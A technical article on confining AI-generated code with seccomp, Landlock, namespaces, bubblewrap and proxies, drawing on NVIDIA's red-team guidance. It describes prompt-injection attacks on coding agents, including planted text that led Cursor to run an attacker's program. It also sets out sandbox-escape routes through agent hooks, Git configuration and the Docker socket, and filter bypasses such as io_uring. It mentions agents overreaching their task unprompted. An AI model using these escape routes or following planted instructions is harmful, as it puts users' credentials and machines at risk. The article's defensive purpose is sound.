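# Sandboxing and least-privilege system-call policies for AI-generated code

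## System calls, sandboxes and code written at run time

A sandbox limits what a running program can reach or change. Operating systems have offered sandboxes for decades, mostly for software that people wrote, tested and shipped before it ran. Coding agents, by contrast, write and run code during a task. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. It writes a shell command or short script, runs it, reads the output and writes the next one. Generated code means the programs and shell commands that a model writes this way and that run without prior human review.

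By default, AI-generated code runs with all the permissions of the user who runs it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a guide from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, describes weaknesses in two common safeguards. Developers can approve each action by hand, but people who must do this repeatedly start approving actions without reading them. The agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but it cannot monitor what that command then launches, so an attacker who cannot call a forbidden tool directly can often reach it through a permitted one. Operating-system limits also apply to anything the command launches, because every process depends on the kernel for whatever it does outside its own memory.

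### A one-line script and its system calls

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It controls the disks and the network card and allocates memory and processor time. A process is a running program together with its private memory. It can compute freely inside that memory, but to open a file, start another process or connect to a network address it must make a system call, a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. Ubuntu's Linux manual page *syscalls* lists several hundred of these calls as of version 5.14 of the kernel. Programs usually make them through functions in the C library, which put the arguments in the right place, pass control to the kernel and then return the result or an error number.

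Suppose a model writes the single line `print("hello world")`, saves it as `hello.py` and runs `python3 hello.py`. Evans (2023), in *Behind "Hello World" on Linux*, followed this script with strace, a tool that runs a command and records the system calls it makes (Void Linux, *strace* manual page). Before Python starts, the shell searches a list of directories for `python3`, using the call `stat` to check each one. It then clones itself. The clone inherits the shell's working directory, environment variables and user identity, so the new process starts with all the user's permissions and any passwords or access tokens in those variables.

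The clone now calls `execve`, which replaces the program inside a process with another one, here the Python interpreter. The kernel reads the interpreter's file and finds the name of the dynamic linker, a helper that loads the shared libraries the interpreter needs. For each library, the linker calls `openat` to open the file and `mmap` to place its contents in memory. A trace that the GitHub user edgarcosta (2024) published of Python 3.8 running an empty file shows the linker loading seven libraries, ranging from the C library to an XML parser. The process makes about 90 calls before the loading is finished.

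Then the interpreter sets itself up. In edgarcosta's trace, it searches for its standard library, lists directories, opens compiled modules for text encodings, and checks how the process handles 62 different signals, using one call for each. Python gets to the script only after this kind of preparation. The `print` line produces one call, `write`, with three arguments: the number 1 (standard output), the text, and the text's length (12 bytes). When the script ends, the process calls `exit_group`, which, according to the Linux man-pages, terminates all of its threads and does not return.

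The model's line therefore accounts for very few of the system calls the kernel receives. *Tracing System Calls in Python* records a single `write` for a similar `print` statement inside a running interpreter, while edgarcosta's trace of a file with no code passes 300 calls. The total depends on the version and the machine. Nagy (2011), in *Anti-bloat side project*, got 670 lines of trace from an empty Python command on Ubuntu. He was answering Rich Felker's claim that Python needed nearly 600 calls for a hello-world program, against about 40 for Perl or Bash and about 3 for a small C program. These numbers are old, but the interpreter still makes far more calls than the script.

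This makes it hard to write a policy, a set of rules that says which operations are allowed. A policy that permits only what the script's text appears to need would stop the interpreter long before it reached the script. But the calls needed for start-up are largely the ones a harmful script would use. For example, `openat` and `read` load the standard library, and they could also load a private SSH key if the call named that file instead.

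### Least privilege and its two aims

In their classic 1975 statement of the principle of least privilege, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege, because fewer programs hold it.

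They also advised that defaults should base access on permission rather than exclusion. Today this means preferring an allowlist, which permits only what it names, to a denylist, which blocks only what it names. A mistake in an allowlist tends to come to light quickly because some legitimate operation fails, whereas a mistake in a denylist can go unnoticed through any amount of normal use. The drawback for generated code is that the legitimate operation that fails may be the user's task.

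Least privilege serves two aims here. The first is to limit the harm a program can do with legitimate operations. A program can delete a home directory without exploiting any kernel flaw, because the user it runs as has permission to do so. The second is to shrink the part of the kernel whose bugs the program can reach. All processes on a machine normally share one kernel, and each system call is a way into its code. If a bug behind one of those calls lets a process take control of the kernel, the process can bypass every rule the kernel enforces. The first 300 calls in edgarcosta's trace use only 27 different system calls. Most of the several hundred others give a script like this one access to kernel code it doesn't need.

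A measure can serve one aim well and do almost nothing for the other. If a sandbox restricts the script to those 27 calls plus `write` and `exit_group`, the script can't reach most of the kernel's entry points, but it can still load the SSH key with `openat` and `read` and print it with `write`. If the script runs on its own kernel, a kernel bug no longer exposes the host directly, but a script with write access to the project can still delete everything in it.

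Published designs differ in how they treat the risk of flaws in the host kernel. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a paper on a lightweight sandbox for agents, trust the host kernel and leave its vulnerabilities out of scope. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not make it mandatory. Its mandatory controls block network access to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project's working directory, and writes to configuration files, all of which are operations that work as intended. That ranking reflects the red team's experience with one kind of attack, injected instructions, and someone who rents out machines to strangers would have good reason to rank the controls differently.

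### Where the harm comes from

Faulty code can cause damage without an attacker. Wang and Zheng give the example of an unintended `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything below it without asking for confirmation. One wrong path in a clean-up script is enough to cause this. NVIDIA's guide excludes inaccurate model output as the user's responsibility, but its rule against writes outside the working directory would also contain many such accidents.

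NVIDIA regards injected instructions as the primary threat. A model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, so a sentence planted in a file can act as an instruction. The guide lists repositories, pull requests, project history and replies from external tools as possible sources. It emphasises the configuration files that agents load for standing instructions, because an attacker who alters one can influence the agent's behaviour for a long time, and an altered file in a shared repository affects everyone who downloads it.

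A poisoned package or repository already contains hostile code, so an attacker doesn't have to mislead the model. An agent that runs `npm install` to fetch a JavaScript library also runs whatever installation scripts come with the package. Wang and Zheng mention the related practice of piping a download straight into a shell, which a generated build script may do on its own. In such cases, the generated command can be sensible and the harm comes from what it fetches.

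A model may also exceed its task without anyone misleading it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a browser agent to reply to issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, with a comment that the work is done. The agent needs no access to the user's account beyond opening that issue and writing in its comment box. But if the user asks for a summary of the issue, and the agent finds that it depends on another one, the user may want both summarised. The paper proposes judging such departures by the source that prompted them and how far they go, neither of which is visible in a system call.

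It is hard to say how often each of these does damage. Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 real attacks on agents and mark which security principles each one violated. Several violated least privilege, including data theft through Microsoft Copilot and a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin. All 11 cases involve an adversary, so they show that injection works against real products, but not how often models make plain mistakes or overreach unprompted.

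A deletion reaches the kernel as the same system call whether it results from a bug, a planted instruction or a model doing more than it was asked. The cause still matters to the sandbox's designer, because only an attacker searches for gaps. Wang and Zheng's memory limits, for example, count what a process requests. They consider this sufficient for buggy code that takes too much memory by accident, but they rate the kernel's own resource controls as stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

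### Why generated code is a special case

An administrator confining a web server runs the same binary for months. The administrator has time to read its documentation or source, trace it under realistic load, remove unused permissions and repair the policy when something breaks. The effort is spread over millions of requests. Christodorescu and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a phone app, which has a fixed purpose and a developer who declares its permissions in advance, so others can examine the code and ask whether it needs them.

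With an agent, as they put it, there is no developer and no app to study, only a task in ordinary language, from which the agent produces many programs as it works. The right policy depends on the task, so it can't be written before the task is known, and it changes when the task changes. When a user follows the GitLab comment with a request for a summary, the agent needs to read rather than write, though the user may not have thought about the change. Clearing the agent's memory and deriving a fresh policy from the new request is safe but discards useful context. Keeping the context means deriving the new policy from material that includes text from strangers.

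The Python interpreter, `/usr/bin/python3`, can stay unchanged for as long as any web server, but the system calls it makes depend on the script it runs. A policy fitted to the interpreter has to allow everything that any script might legitimately do, which is almost the same as having no policy, while one fitted to a single script is out of date when the next script runs.

Generated programs are also short-lived and frequent. Wang and Zheng describe single tasks that invoke package installers, test runners and Python snippets dozens of times a minute. A server sets up its sandbox once and then runs for weeks. At thirty runs a minute, however, a start-up time of 300 milliseconds, roughly what they report for a Docker container, means nine seconds of waiting in every minute. A person also cannot write a policy by hand for a script that finishes in a twentieth of a second.

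Steps within a single task can need different permissions. An `npm install` step needs network access and write access to the package folder. The tests that run next execute the newly downloaded code and should have neither. A single policy for the whole task has to allow what the most demanding step requires, so the tests keep the installer's network access. Wang and Zheng connect this to what security writers call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Any process that has all three can leak the data if the untrusted content contains the right instruction, and an ordinary agent step often needs all three. Wang and Zheng propose dividing the task so that the part that handles untrusted content has no network access and the part with network access never sees that content. This requires telling the parts apart,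 but the information needed to do so, such as which tool is about to run or what the previous step did, is often available only during the run.

A sandbox can limit AI-generated code in three ways. The kernel can check which operation a process requests before carrying it out, as with a seccomp filter. It can also check which file, port or other object the operation would touch, as with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process restrict its own access. Finally, the sandbox can give the code a separate kernel, for instance inside a microVM (a small virtual machine that starts quickly), so that its system calls do not go straight to the host's kernel.

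## How a seccomp filter decides on a system call

Seccomp, short for secure computing, is a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a process can make. Andrea Arcangeli added it to Linux in 2005 so people could rent out processor time to untrusted programs, according to *Seccomp-BPF*, a technical walk-through of the feature. In the original version, now called strict mode, a process can make only four calls: `read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`, which resumes a program after it has handled a signal. The kernel kills a process that tries to make any other call.

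Strict mode still suits code that turns a given input into an output and needs nothing else. Kelly and Fuh (2025), in *Sandboxing*, recommend it for most compression, encryption and mathematical libraries. They run the library in a separate process, connect that process to the main program by pipes, and switch on strict mode before any input arrives. They tried this with zlib, a widely used compression library, and had to change how they built it but not its source code. Loading shared libraries and allocating memory in the usual way both involve forbidden calls, so they linked everything into one file and added a small allocator that hands out memory reserved in advance. An attacker who takes over the zlib process with a malicious input can waste processor time or falsify the output but cannot open a file.

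Kelly and Fuh assume that the library is harmless until an input hijacks it. They also built a malicious library that ran its own code before the process entered strict mode, which later let it copy data into a file. Generated code poses the same problem, so the limits must be in place before its first line runs. But a launcher, the trusted program that starts the code, can't enter strict mode and then start Python, because strict mode forbids `execve`. Python couldn't run in strict mode anyway, because that mode also forbids `openat` and `exit_group`.

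### What goes into a filter and what comes out

Filter mode, added in Linux 3.5 in 2012, lets a process supply its own rules as a short program. The program is written in the language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), originally a tool for selecting network packets. The kernel runs this program at every system call, before executing the call.

The filter's only input is a small record. According to the Linux man page *seccomp(2)*, it contains the system call number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the machine instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments. The filter can load a 32-bit piece of this record, compare it with a constant, jump to a later instruction and return a result. It can have at most 4,096 instructions. It keeps no memory between calls, so it cannot express a rule such as "no network access after the script has read the key file".

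The filter returns an action and, for some actions, a number such as an error code. The table lists the actions in order of precedence, highest first.

| Action | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill the process | Ends the whole process without carrying out the call |
| Kill the thread | Ends only the thread that made the call, which can leave the rest of the process in a corrupt state |
| Signal | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal that the program can handle |
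| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chose |
| Forward | Passes the call to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox |
| Trace | Notifies an attached debugger, which can skip or change the call |
| Log | Records the call and carries it out |
| Allow | Carries out the call |

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on each system call, starting with the newest, and takes the returned action that is highest in the table. If one filter allows `socket` and another returns an error, the process gets the error. For the same reason, a call never reaches a supervisor if any filter returns an error for it. If a filter returns an action the kernel doesn't recognize, the kernel treats it as a kill action.

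### A short filter and two calls

Suppose a launcher should let a Python script work with local files but not open internet connections. A suitable filter, in pseudocode, is:

```
BASE = calls for start-up, files, output, local connections and exit

1  if the architecture is not x86-64          -> kill the process
2  if the call is in BASE                     -> allow
3  if the call is socket:
4      first argument is AF_INET or AF_INET6  -> return error EACCES
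5      first argument is AF_UNIX              -> allow
6  anything else                              -> return error EPERM
```

A socket is one end of a connection, and the first argument of `socket` specifies which kind to create. `AF_INET` is for IPv4, `AF_INET6` is for IPv6, and `AF_UNIX` is for connections between processes on the same machine.

When the script runs `open("data.csv")`, the C library makes the system call `openat`, which is number 257 on x86-64, the architecture of most PCs and servers. The record contains that number, the code for x86-64, and the arguments, including the memory address where the file's path begins. Line 1 doesn't apply. Line 2 allows `openat` because it is in the base set, and the kernel then opens the file if the usual file permissions allow it.

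Next the script runs `socket.socket()`, which requests an `AF_INET` socket by default. The call number is 41 and the first argument is 2, the value of `AF_INET`. The call isn't in the base set, so the filter goes on to line 3 and then line 4, which returns `EACCES` before the kernel starts creating the socket. Python receives the error number and raises a `PermissionError`.

Line 5 names the one permitted kind of socket, rather than allowing everything line 4 has not refused, because a script may be able to disguise a refused value. The kernel uses only the lower 32 bits of this argument, but the record contains all 64. If the filter compared all 64, a hostile script could set a bit in the unused half, and line 4 would fail to match even though the kernel would still read the value as `AF_INET`. The altered value would not match line 5 either, so it would reach line 6 and the script would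 get an error. If line 5 instead allowed every other kind of socket, the script would get its internet connection. Linux man-pages strongly recommend allowlists partly because a program can often change how a value is represented without changing what it means.

The rule also covers only the creation of sockets. If the launcher passed the script an open internet connection, the script could use it with `read` and `write`, which are both in the base set.

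Filtering adds little time to a system call. In *SysComb*, a paper on changing filters while a program runs, Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) timed a million calls to `getpid`, which does little more than look up the process's number. The calls averaged 166 nanoseconds without a filter and 217 with one. At that rate, filtering would add about 15 microseconds to the roughly 300 calls that Python makes when it starts. They also measured nine servers and databases under load. At the 90th percentile, response times rose by less than 0.2% for the web servers Apache and Nginx, and by about 10% for Lighttpd, the worst case. The delay grows with each filter a process adds, because the kernel runs them all.

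### Returning an error or killing the process

When line 4 returns an error, the script can catch it and continue. If it doesn't, Python prints the error and the line of the script that caused it, and the agent can read both and try something else. If line 4 killed the process instead, the agent would see neither. Korchagin tested this with a small program in *Sandboxing in Linux with zero lines of code*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, and the shell reported only "Bad system call". A killed script can also leave a half-written file behind.

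Korchagin still advises killing in most cases, because returning an error lets hostile code try again. In his example, a filter refuses `read`, so the attacker's code tries `pread`, then `readv`, then one of several more obscure calls that also read data. This is a serious problem for a denylist whose author forgot one of those calls, but much less so for an allowlist, which refuses every call its author didn't permit. Killing also achieves less against an agent than against a server. When a hijacked server dies, the attacker loses their foothold, but an agent whose script dies usually writes another, and a planted instruction may still be in the text the model is working from.

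Errors can also mislead. Korchagin had a filter answer `uname`, which asks for the name of the operating system, with the error for a broken network, and his program reported "Network is down". Even a sensible choice such as `EPERM` is ambiguous, because the kernel returns the same error for many ordinary refusals. A model that reads "Operation not permitted" may change file permissions or try `sudo`, neither of which will help. The filter can instead return `ENOSYS`, which means that the kernel doesn't have the call. Some libraries then switch to an older call, which is useful if the filter permits that call.

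The launcher can use the kernel's log to give the model better information about refused calls. If the launcher sets a logging flag when it installs the filter, the kernel can record every action except "allow". A log entry in *Seccomp-BPF* shows the process, the call number and the architecture. A launcher with permission to read the log could use these details to tell the model that the sandbox refused an internet socket.

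For an agent, then, it makes sense to return errors for calls that a legitimate script might make and to kill only for calls that no legitimate script would make. Line 1 covers such a case, since a 64-bit Python interpreter has no reason to make calls in another architecture's format. The sample filter in Linux man-pages divides the two actions the same way.

### Inheritance and one-way tightening

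A filter applies to the process that installs it, so the launcher needs a way to confine a program that has no seccomp code of its own. The launcher clones itself, and the clone installs the filter and then calls `execve` to become Python. The filter stays in force across `execve`, and any process that Python starts inherits it. An installation script run by `npm install` is therefore under the same filter as the command that launched it.

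With this method, the filter must allow `execve`, because the cloned process needs it to start Python. Korchagin describes the same restriction in systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines. Cloudflare's tool avoids this restriction by loading a small library into the new program. The library installs the filter after `execve` but before the program's main code runs, so the filter can forbid `execve` altogether. Forbidding `execve` would work for a Python script that starts no other programs, but not for most shell commands, because a shell uses `execve` for nearly every command it runs.

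A filter covers only the thread that installs it and any threads or processes that thread starts later. If a program already has several threads, the others remain unfiltered unless the program has the kernel apply the filter to all of them. A fresh clone has a single thread, which is another reason to install the filter at that point.

An ordinary process must set a flag called `no_new_privs` before it can install a filter. This flag stops the process from gaining privileges by starting a program such as `sudo`, which normally runs with administrator rights no matter who starts it. The flag prevents an attack described in the Linux man-pages. Some programs start with administrator rights and give them up by calling `setuid`. An attacker could write a filter that skips `setuid` and returns 0, the value for success, and then start one of these programs. The program would keep its administrator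 rights while its code assumed they were gone, and the attacker might be able to make it do damage. Processes that already have `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a powerful administrative permission, do not have to set the flag. The flag also causes commands such as `sudo apt install` to fail when generated code runs them, even if the user could normally run them.

No system call removes a filter. A process can add more if the installed filters allow it, but the order of precedence means a new filter can only take permissions away. If a script installs a filter that allows everything, the kernel still runs the old one and follows the stricter action. Rossi and colleagues note that a filter can be tightened but never relaxed. The protection depends on this, because code that could loosen its own filter would not be confined.

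The rule is inconvenient when a task's needs grow. If a script under the filter above later needs to download something, the filter can't be changed to let that process open an internet socket. The launcher, which stayed outside the filter, has to start a new process with a different filter, and any data the old process held in memory is lost unless the process saved it first. The alternative is to use one broad filter for the whole task.

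### What a filter cannot check

The record for `openat` contains the memory address of the path but not the path itself. Opening a private SSH key produces the same call number as opening `data.csv`, and the filter cannot tell from the memory address which file the script named, so it must allow both or refuse both. The call `connect` also takes a pointer to the network address, so a filter can block internet sockets altogether but cannot permit one package server and block the rest.

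This limit is deliberate. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that it protects against check-then-use races, in which data changes after it is checked but before it is used. If a filter could read the path, one thread of a hostile script could ask to open `data.csv`, and a second thread could overwrite the text with the path of the SSH key after the filter had approved the call but before the kernel opened the file. The arguments in the record are safe from this because the script cannot change them once the call has begun. The documentation also states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes, to be combined with other controls.

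Even rules about plain numbers can give less protection than they appear to. *Seccomp-BPF* presents a filter that allows `write` only to standard output and standard error, and calls this the core pattern for preventing data theft. But the filter allows every other system call without a check, so a hostile program could send the data with `sendto` or `writev` instead. It could also use `dup2` to make file descriptor 1, normally standard output, refer to a network connection, and then call `write` as the filter permits.

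System call numbers also depend on the architecture. On x86-64, number 5 is `fstat`, a harmless call that returns information about an open file. But 64-bit machines can usually run 32-bit programs too, and in the 32-bit numbering, 5 is `open`. If a filter allowed number 5 without checking the architecture, a script could switch to the 32-bit convention and call `open`, which the filter was never meant to allow. Line 1 prevents this by checking the architecture. x32, a variant of x86-64, uses the same architecture code but sets one extra bit in its call numbers, so a denylist has to cover both forms of every call it blocks. In an allowlist, the x32 numbers match no entry and reach the final line.

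An allowlist can also go out of date when the C library's maintainers change which system call a function uses, even if the program stays the same. Since version 2.26, the `open` function in glibc, the most common C library on Linux, has used the `openat` system call on all architectures. A filter that listed only `open` would have worked before that update but blocked every attempt to open a file after it. The same function can also make different system calls on different processors, so a filter that works on an x86-64 laptop may fail on an Arm server.

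Some functions normally run without making a system call. Programs usually read the time from memory that the kernel shares with them, so blocking `clock_gettime` doesn't hide the time from a script. On some machines, however, `clock_gettime` falls back to the real system call, and a script that worked elsewhere fails because its filter doesn't allow the call.

A kernel update can have the same effect. Linux 6.11 introduced `uretprobe`, a call that speeds up a tracing facility and that no ordinary program would make on its own. LWN, a news site about Linux development, reports that it caused containers to crash under Docker, whose default policy blocks calls it does not list. Such failures may also stay hidden for a long time. The Linux man-pages warn that tests can miss them when the blocked call occurs only in a rarely used part of a program, and generated code has usually not been tested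 before.

### Requests that bypass the filter through io_uring

A program can use io_uring, an interface for fast input and output, to request operations without making a separate system call for each one. It calls `io_uring_setup` to create queues in memory that it shares with the kernel. It then places requests, such as opening a file or creating a socket, in one queue and collects the results from another. The filter runs on the calls that set up and operate the queues but not on the requests inside them. If the base set in the example included the io_uring calls, a script could create an internet socket through the queue, and line 4 would never run.

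Jens Axboe, who develops io_uring, acknowledges the problem in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026). He writes that seccomp works when the call number and arguments are enough to decide, and that otherwise its users can do little except disable io_uring entirely. Docker's default profile disables it, as *am i still contained* (2025) mentions. Line 6 of the example filter has the same effect, because `io_uring_setup` is not in the base set. Returning an error is better here, since a library that tries io_uring first can then fall back on ordinary calls.

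Linux 7.0 offers another way by giving io_uring its own BPF filters. According to the message that accompanied the change, quoted by Leemhuis, these filters run after the kernel has initialised a request and can check some details that seccomp can't. One of the patches listed in Axboe's *io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026) lets a filter inspect the options for opening a file, which the corresponding system call, `openat2`, passes through a pointer. According to Arch Linux's *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a filter can apply to a single set of queues or to all those that a task creates from then on. Child processes inherit a task's filter and cannot loosen it, but queues that the task created earlier remain unfiltered.

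A launcher on a new enough kernel could therefore let generated code use io_uring under restrictions. It would have to express the same policy once for system calls and again for io_uring requests, and hostile code could exploit any difference between the two. Few generated scripts are likely to need the extra speed, so denying `io_uring_setup` is still simpler for most of them.

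## Limiting files, network and credentials

A script that summarises `data.csv` and a script that steals an SSH key both call `openat`, and a seccomp filter can't distinguish the two calls. The kernel can distinguish them only after it has followed the path to a file. Linux gives ordinary users two ways to apply rules at that point. Landlock checks the file against a list of permitted directories. Namespaces change what the process finds on the machine, so that the directory holding the key is absent.

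### Landlock rules for files and ports

Landlock, added in Linux 5.13 in 2021, lets a process confine itself with three system calls. The process first calls `landlock_create_ruleset` to state which kinds of access the rules will control, such as reading or deleting files. The new ruleset forbids all of them. The process then calls `landlock_add_rule` once for each exception, passing an open directory and the kinds of access to allow in and below it. Finally, it calls `landlock_restrict_self` to enforce the ruleset. Landlock has the same rules as seccomp on `no_new_privs`, inheritance and one-way tightening, so a launcher can confine Python in the same way.

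A ruleset for the `data.csv` script could look like this in pseudocode:

```
CONTROL: read, list, execute, write, create, delete, connect by TCP

allow  /usr                 read, list, execute
allow  /etc                 read, list
allow  /home/ana/project    read, list, write, create, delete
allow  TCP port 443         connect
```

When the script opens `data.csv`, the kernel finds the file and then checks the directories above it for a rule that permits reading. It finds one on the project directory and opens the file. For `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, it checks `.ssh`, `ana`, `home` and the root directory, finds no such rule, and returns `EACCES`. A symbolic link from the project to the key doesn't help the script, because the kernel follows the link before it checks. A second thread also gains nothing by overwriting the path, because the kernel checks the file it is about to open. This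 avoids the check-then-use race that keeps seccomp filters from reading paths.

Any kind of access that the ruleset doesn't mention stays unrestricted, and older kernels offer fewer kinds to mention.

| Landlock version | Linux version | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between directories, which version 1 always refused |
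| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files |
| 4 | 6.7 | Using TCP ports |
| 5 | 6.10 | Sending special commands to devices |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract sockets (local sockets that have a name but no file) |

Under version 2, a script that couldn't write to a file could still empty it by truncating it. Under version 5, it could still kill the user's editor with a signal. A launcher on an old kernel must either accept such gaps or refuse to run. Wang and Zheng's sandbox refuses to start without version 6, which is the safer choice for code that nobody has read.

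Landlock's rules can only grant access. A rule that permits writing to the project covers everything in it, including `.git/config`, and the launcher can't add an exception. The launcher could instead grant write access to each subdirectory separately, but then the script couldn't create a new file at the top of the project. Port rules specify a port but no address, so the ruleset above permits a connection to port 443 on any machine. Wang and Zheng note that Landlock doesn't cover UDP, which most name lookups use, or ICMP, which `ping` uses. A launcher can block both with a seccomp filter, which can check the socket type because it is a plain number.

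File-based sockets are a more serious gap. The limits in version 6 apply only to abstract sockets, so a confined script can still connect to a file-based one if the usual file permissions allow it. On many developers' machines, one such socket controls Docker, and a program that can use the socket can have Docker start a container with access to the whole home directory.

### Namespaces and bubblewrap

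A namespace gives a group of processes their own version of something that processes normally share. In a mount namespace, they have their own arrangement of directories. In a process namespace, they can't see or signal processes outside it. A new network namespace has no outside connections. Creating these normally requires administrator rights, but Linux also has user namespaces, in which an ordinary user has administrator rights only inside the namespace. Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces because they give ordinary users access to kernel code once open only to administrators. A launcher that uses user namespaces limits the script's access to files but may depend on a kernel setting that exposes more kernel bugs.

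Bubblewrap is a small launcher that sets up namespaces from its command line. It starts with an empty root directory and adds only what the options list:

```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr  --ro-bind /etc /etc \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --proc /proc  --dev /dev  --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git \
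      --unshare-pid  --unshare-net \
      python3 /home/ana/project/hello.py
```

Here `--bind` makes a directory available for reading and writing, `--ro-bind` makes it read-only, and the two `--unshare` options create the process and network namespaces. The second line for the project mounts a read-only `.git` on top of the writable project, so the agent can edit the source code but can't commit its changes. This is the kind of exception Landlock can't express. A mount needs an existing target, so to protect a configuration file that doesn't exist yet, the launcher has to create an empty one.

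A script that looks for the SSH key under Bubblewrap gets "No such file or directory", while under Landlock it would get "Permission denied". Both prevent theft of the key, but under Bubblewrap an agent may wrongly conclude that a legitimate file doesn't exist and try to create it again. Docker's control socket is also missing, because nothing on the Bubblewrap command line includes it.

Wang and Zheng put Bubblewrap's start-up time at about 30 milliseconds, a tenth of their figure for Docker and five times that of their own tool. They object that Bubblewrap can't allow some hosts and block others, so a script gets either the machine's whole network or none of it. A launcher can work around this by placing a socket file inside the sandbox that connects to a proxy outside, which controls where each connection may go.

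The comparable feature on macOS is Seatbelt, a sandbox in the kernel. The launcher supplies a profile of rules for operations such as reading files, writing files and opening connections, with the paths or ports each rule covers. Later rules override earlier ones, so a profile can permit writes to the project and then forbid them in `.git`. Network rules can name a port but can only distinguish the Mac itself from all other hosts, so here too the launcher needs a proxy to allow some sites and block others. Apple has long marked the command that applies custom profiles as deprecated but still ships it, and coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, rely on it.

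### Files that trusted programs run later

One of the two file-writing controls that NVIDIA's red team calls mandatory blocks writes outside the project directory. The shell runs `~/.zshrc` every time the user opens a terminal, so code that can add a line to it will soon run outside the sandbox. Code that can edit `~/.gitconfig` or `~/.curlrc` can redirect data to an attacker's server, and code that can write to `~/.local/bin` can put a fake `python` or `node` there for the user to run. The guide lets users approve writes outside the project, except to sensitive paths on an organisation-wide blocklist.

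The other control blocks writes to the agent's own configuration, including files inside the project. Many agents support hooks, which are shell commands that run on events such as the user submitting a prompt. Their settings can also contain the commands that start tool servers. These commands often run outside the sandbox, so a script that edits the settings can escape without attacking the kernel. NVIDIA rules out agent edits to these files even with the user's approval, so the user must make any change by hand.

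The guide gives no measurements, but later flaws support this rule. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs. One vulnerability listed in stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* (2026) is that the product ran certain Git commands on the host using the project's own Git configuration. Code with write access to the project could therefore make Git start a program of its choice on the host, with the user's permissions. Docker fixed this in version 0.50.0. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese summary of a Docker article, reports that the security company Pillar Security found sandbox escapes that worked in a similar way in four coding agents. The agent wrote a file inside the sandbox, and a tool outside later trusted it.

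A list of protected files can't cover every such case. An agent may have good reason to edit a `Makefile`, which contains the commands that build a project, and the developer may then run it outside the sandbox. The same goes for tests. @IT mentions an option in Docker Sandboxes that gives the agent its own copy of the project, so that its changes don't reach the developer's copy as it works. The developer can then read the changes first, though `git diff` doesn't show changes to Git hooks.

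Environment variables can act as configuration too, and file rules don't cover them. @IT describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor that let text planted in a document lead the agent to change the variable that sets which program Git uses to display output. Cursor didn't ask the user to approve the shell command that made this change. When the user then approved a harmless Git command, Git started the attacker's program. In a sandbox, the attacker's program would still run but would find no SSH key to steal.

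### From addresses to requests

NVIDIA's remaining mandatory control blocks connections to arbitrary sites. An open connection can give an attacker a remote shell on the machine, and it lets code send out source files, SSH keys or the access tokens that developers often keep in a project's `.env` file. NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the project. That ranking makes sense if stolen data can't leave the machine, but the agent itself can usually send it out. If a script prints a key, the key enters the text the model works from, and the model may later repeat it in a comment or a web request. Blocking the read is safer than relying on the network rules to stop the leak.

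An allowlist of sites works better when it can check more of the connection. If an agent posts the comment on GitLab issue 745 from the earlier example, the request goes to `https://gitlab.com/api/v4/projects/12/issues/745/notes`.

| Control | What it can check |
|---|---|
| Address and port rule | The server's numerical address and port 443 |
| Proxy that doesn't decrypt | The host name, `gitlab.com` |
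| Proxy that decrypts | The host name, the method (`POST`) and the path to issue 745 |

IP addresses are an unreliable way to decide which sites to allow, because large hosting companies serve many sites from the same address. Wang and Zheng warn that a model allowed to reach `api.openai.com` on port 443 can also reach an attacker's site behind the same address. Docker (2026) mentions in its release notes for Docker Sandboxes that blocking by host name has limits when an allowed host and a denied host share an address.

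A proxy can learn the host name without decrypting anything. Programs configured to use the proxy send it a request for `gitlab.com:443` before encryption begins. The name also appears in the first message of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, so that a server with many sites can choose the right certificate. That second source is becoming less reliable. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that Encrypted Client Hello, which the OpenSSL library added in version 4.0, hides the real name in an encrypted part of the message. Someone watching the connection may then learn that it goes to Cloudflare but not which Cloudflare customer it is for.

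The proxy has to decrypt the request to check its method and path. When the script connects to `gitlab.com`, the proxy takes the site's place by presenting a certificate for `gitlab.com` that it signed itself. The script's TLS library would normally reject this certificate because no authority it trusts has signed it, so the launcher adds the proxy's signing certificate to the sandbox's list of trusted authorities before the code starts. The proxy can then read the request, apply its rules and send it to the real site over a second encrypted connection.

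Wang and Zheng make decryption optional for this reason. Without decryption, their tool restricts HTTPS traffic only by destination. Some programs keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities and need separate configuration, while others accept only one particular certificate and stop working when the proxy presents its own. The proxy's signing key must stay outside the sandbox, since anyone who has the key can impersonate any site to the programs that trust it.

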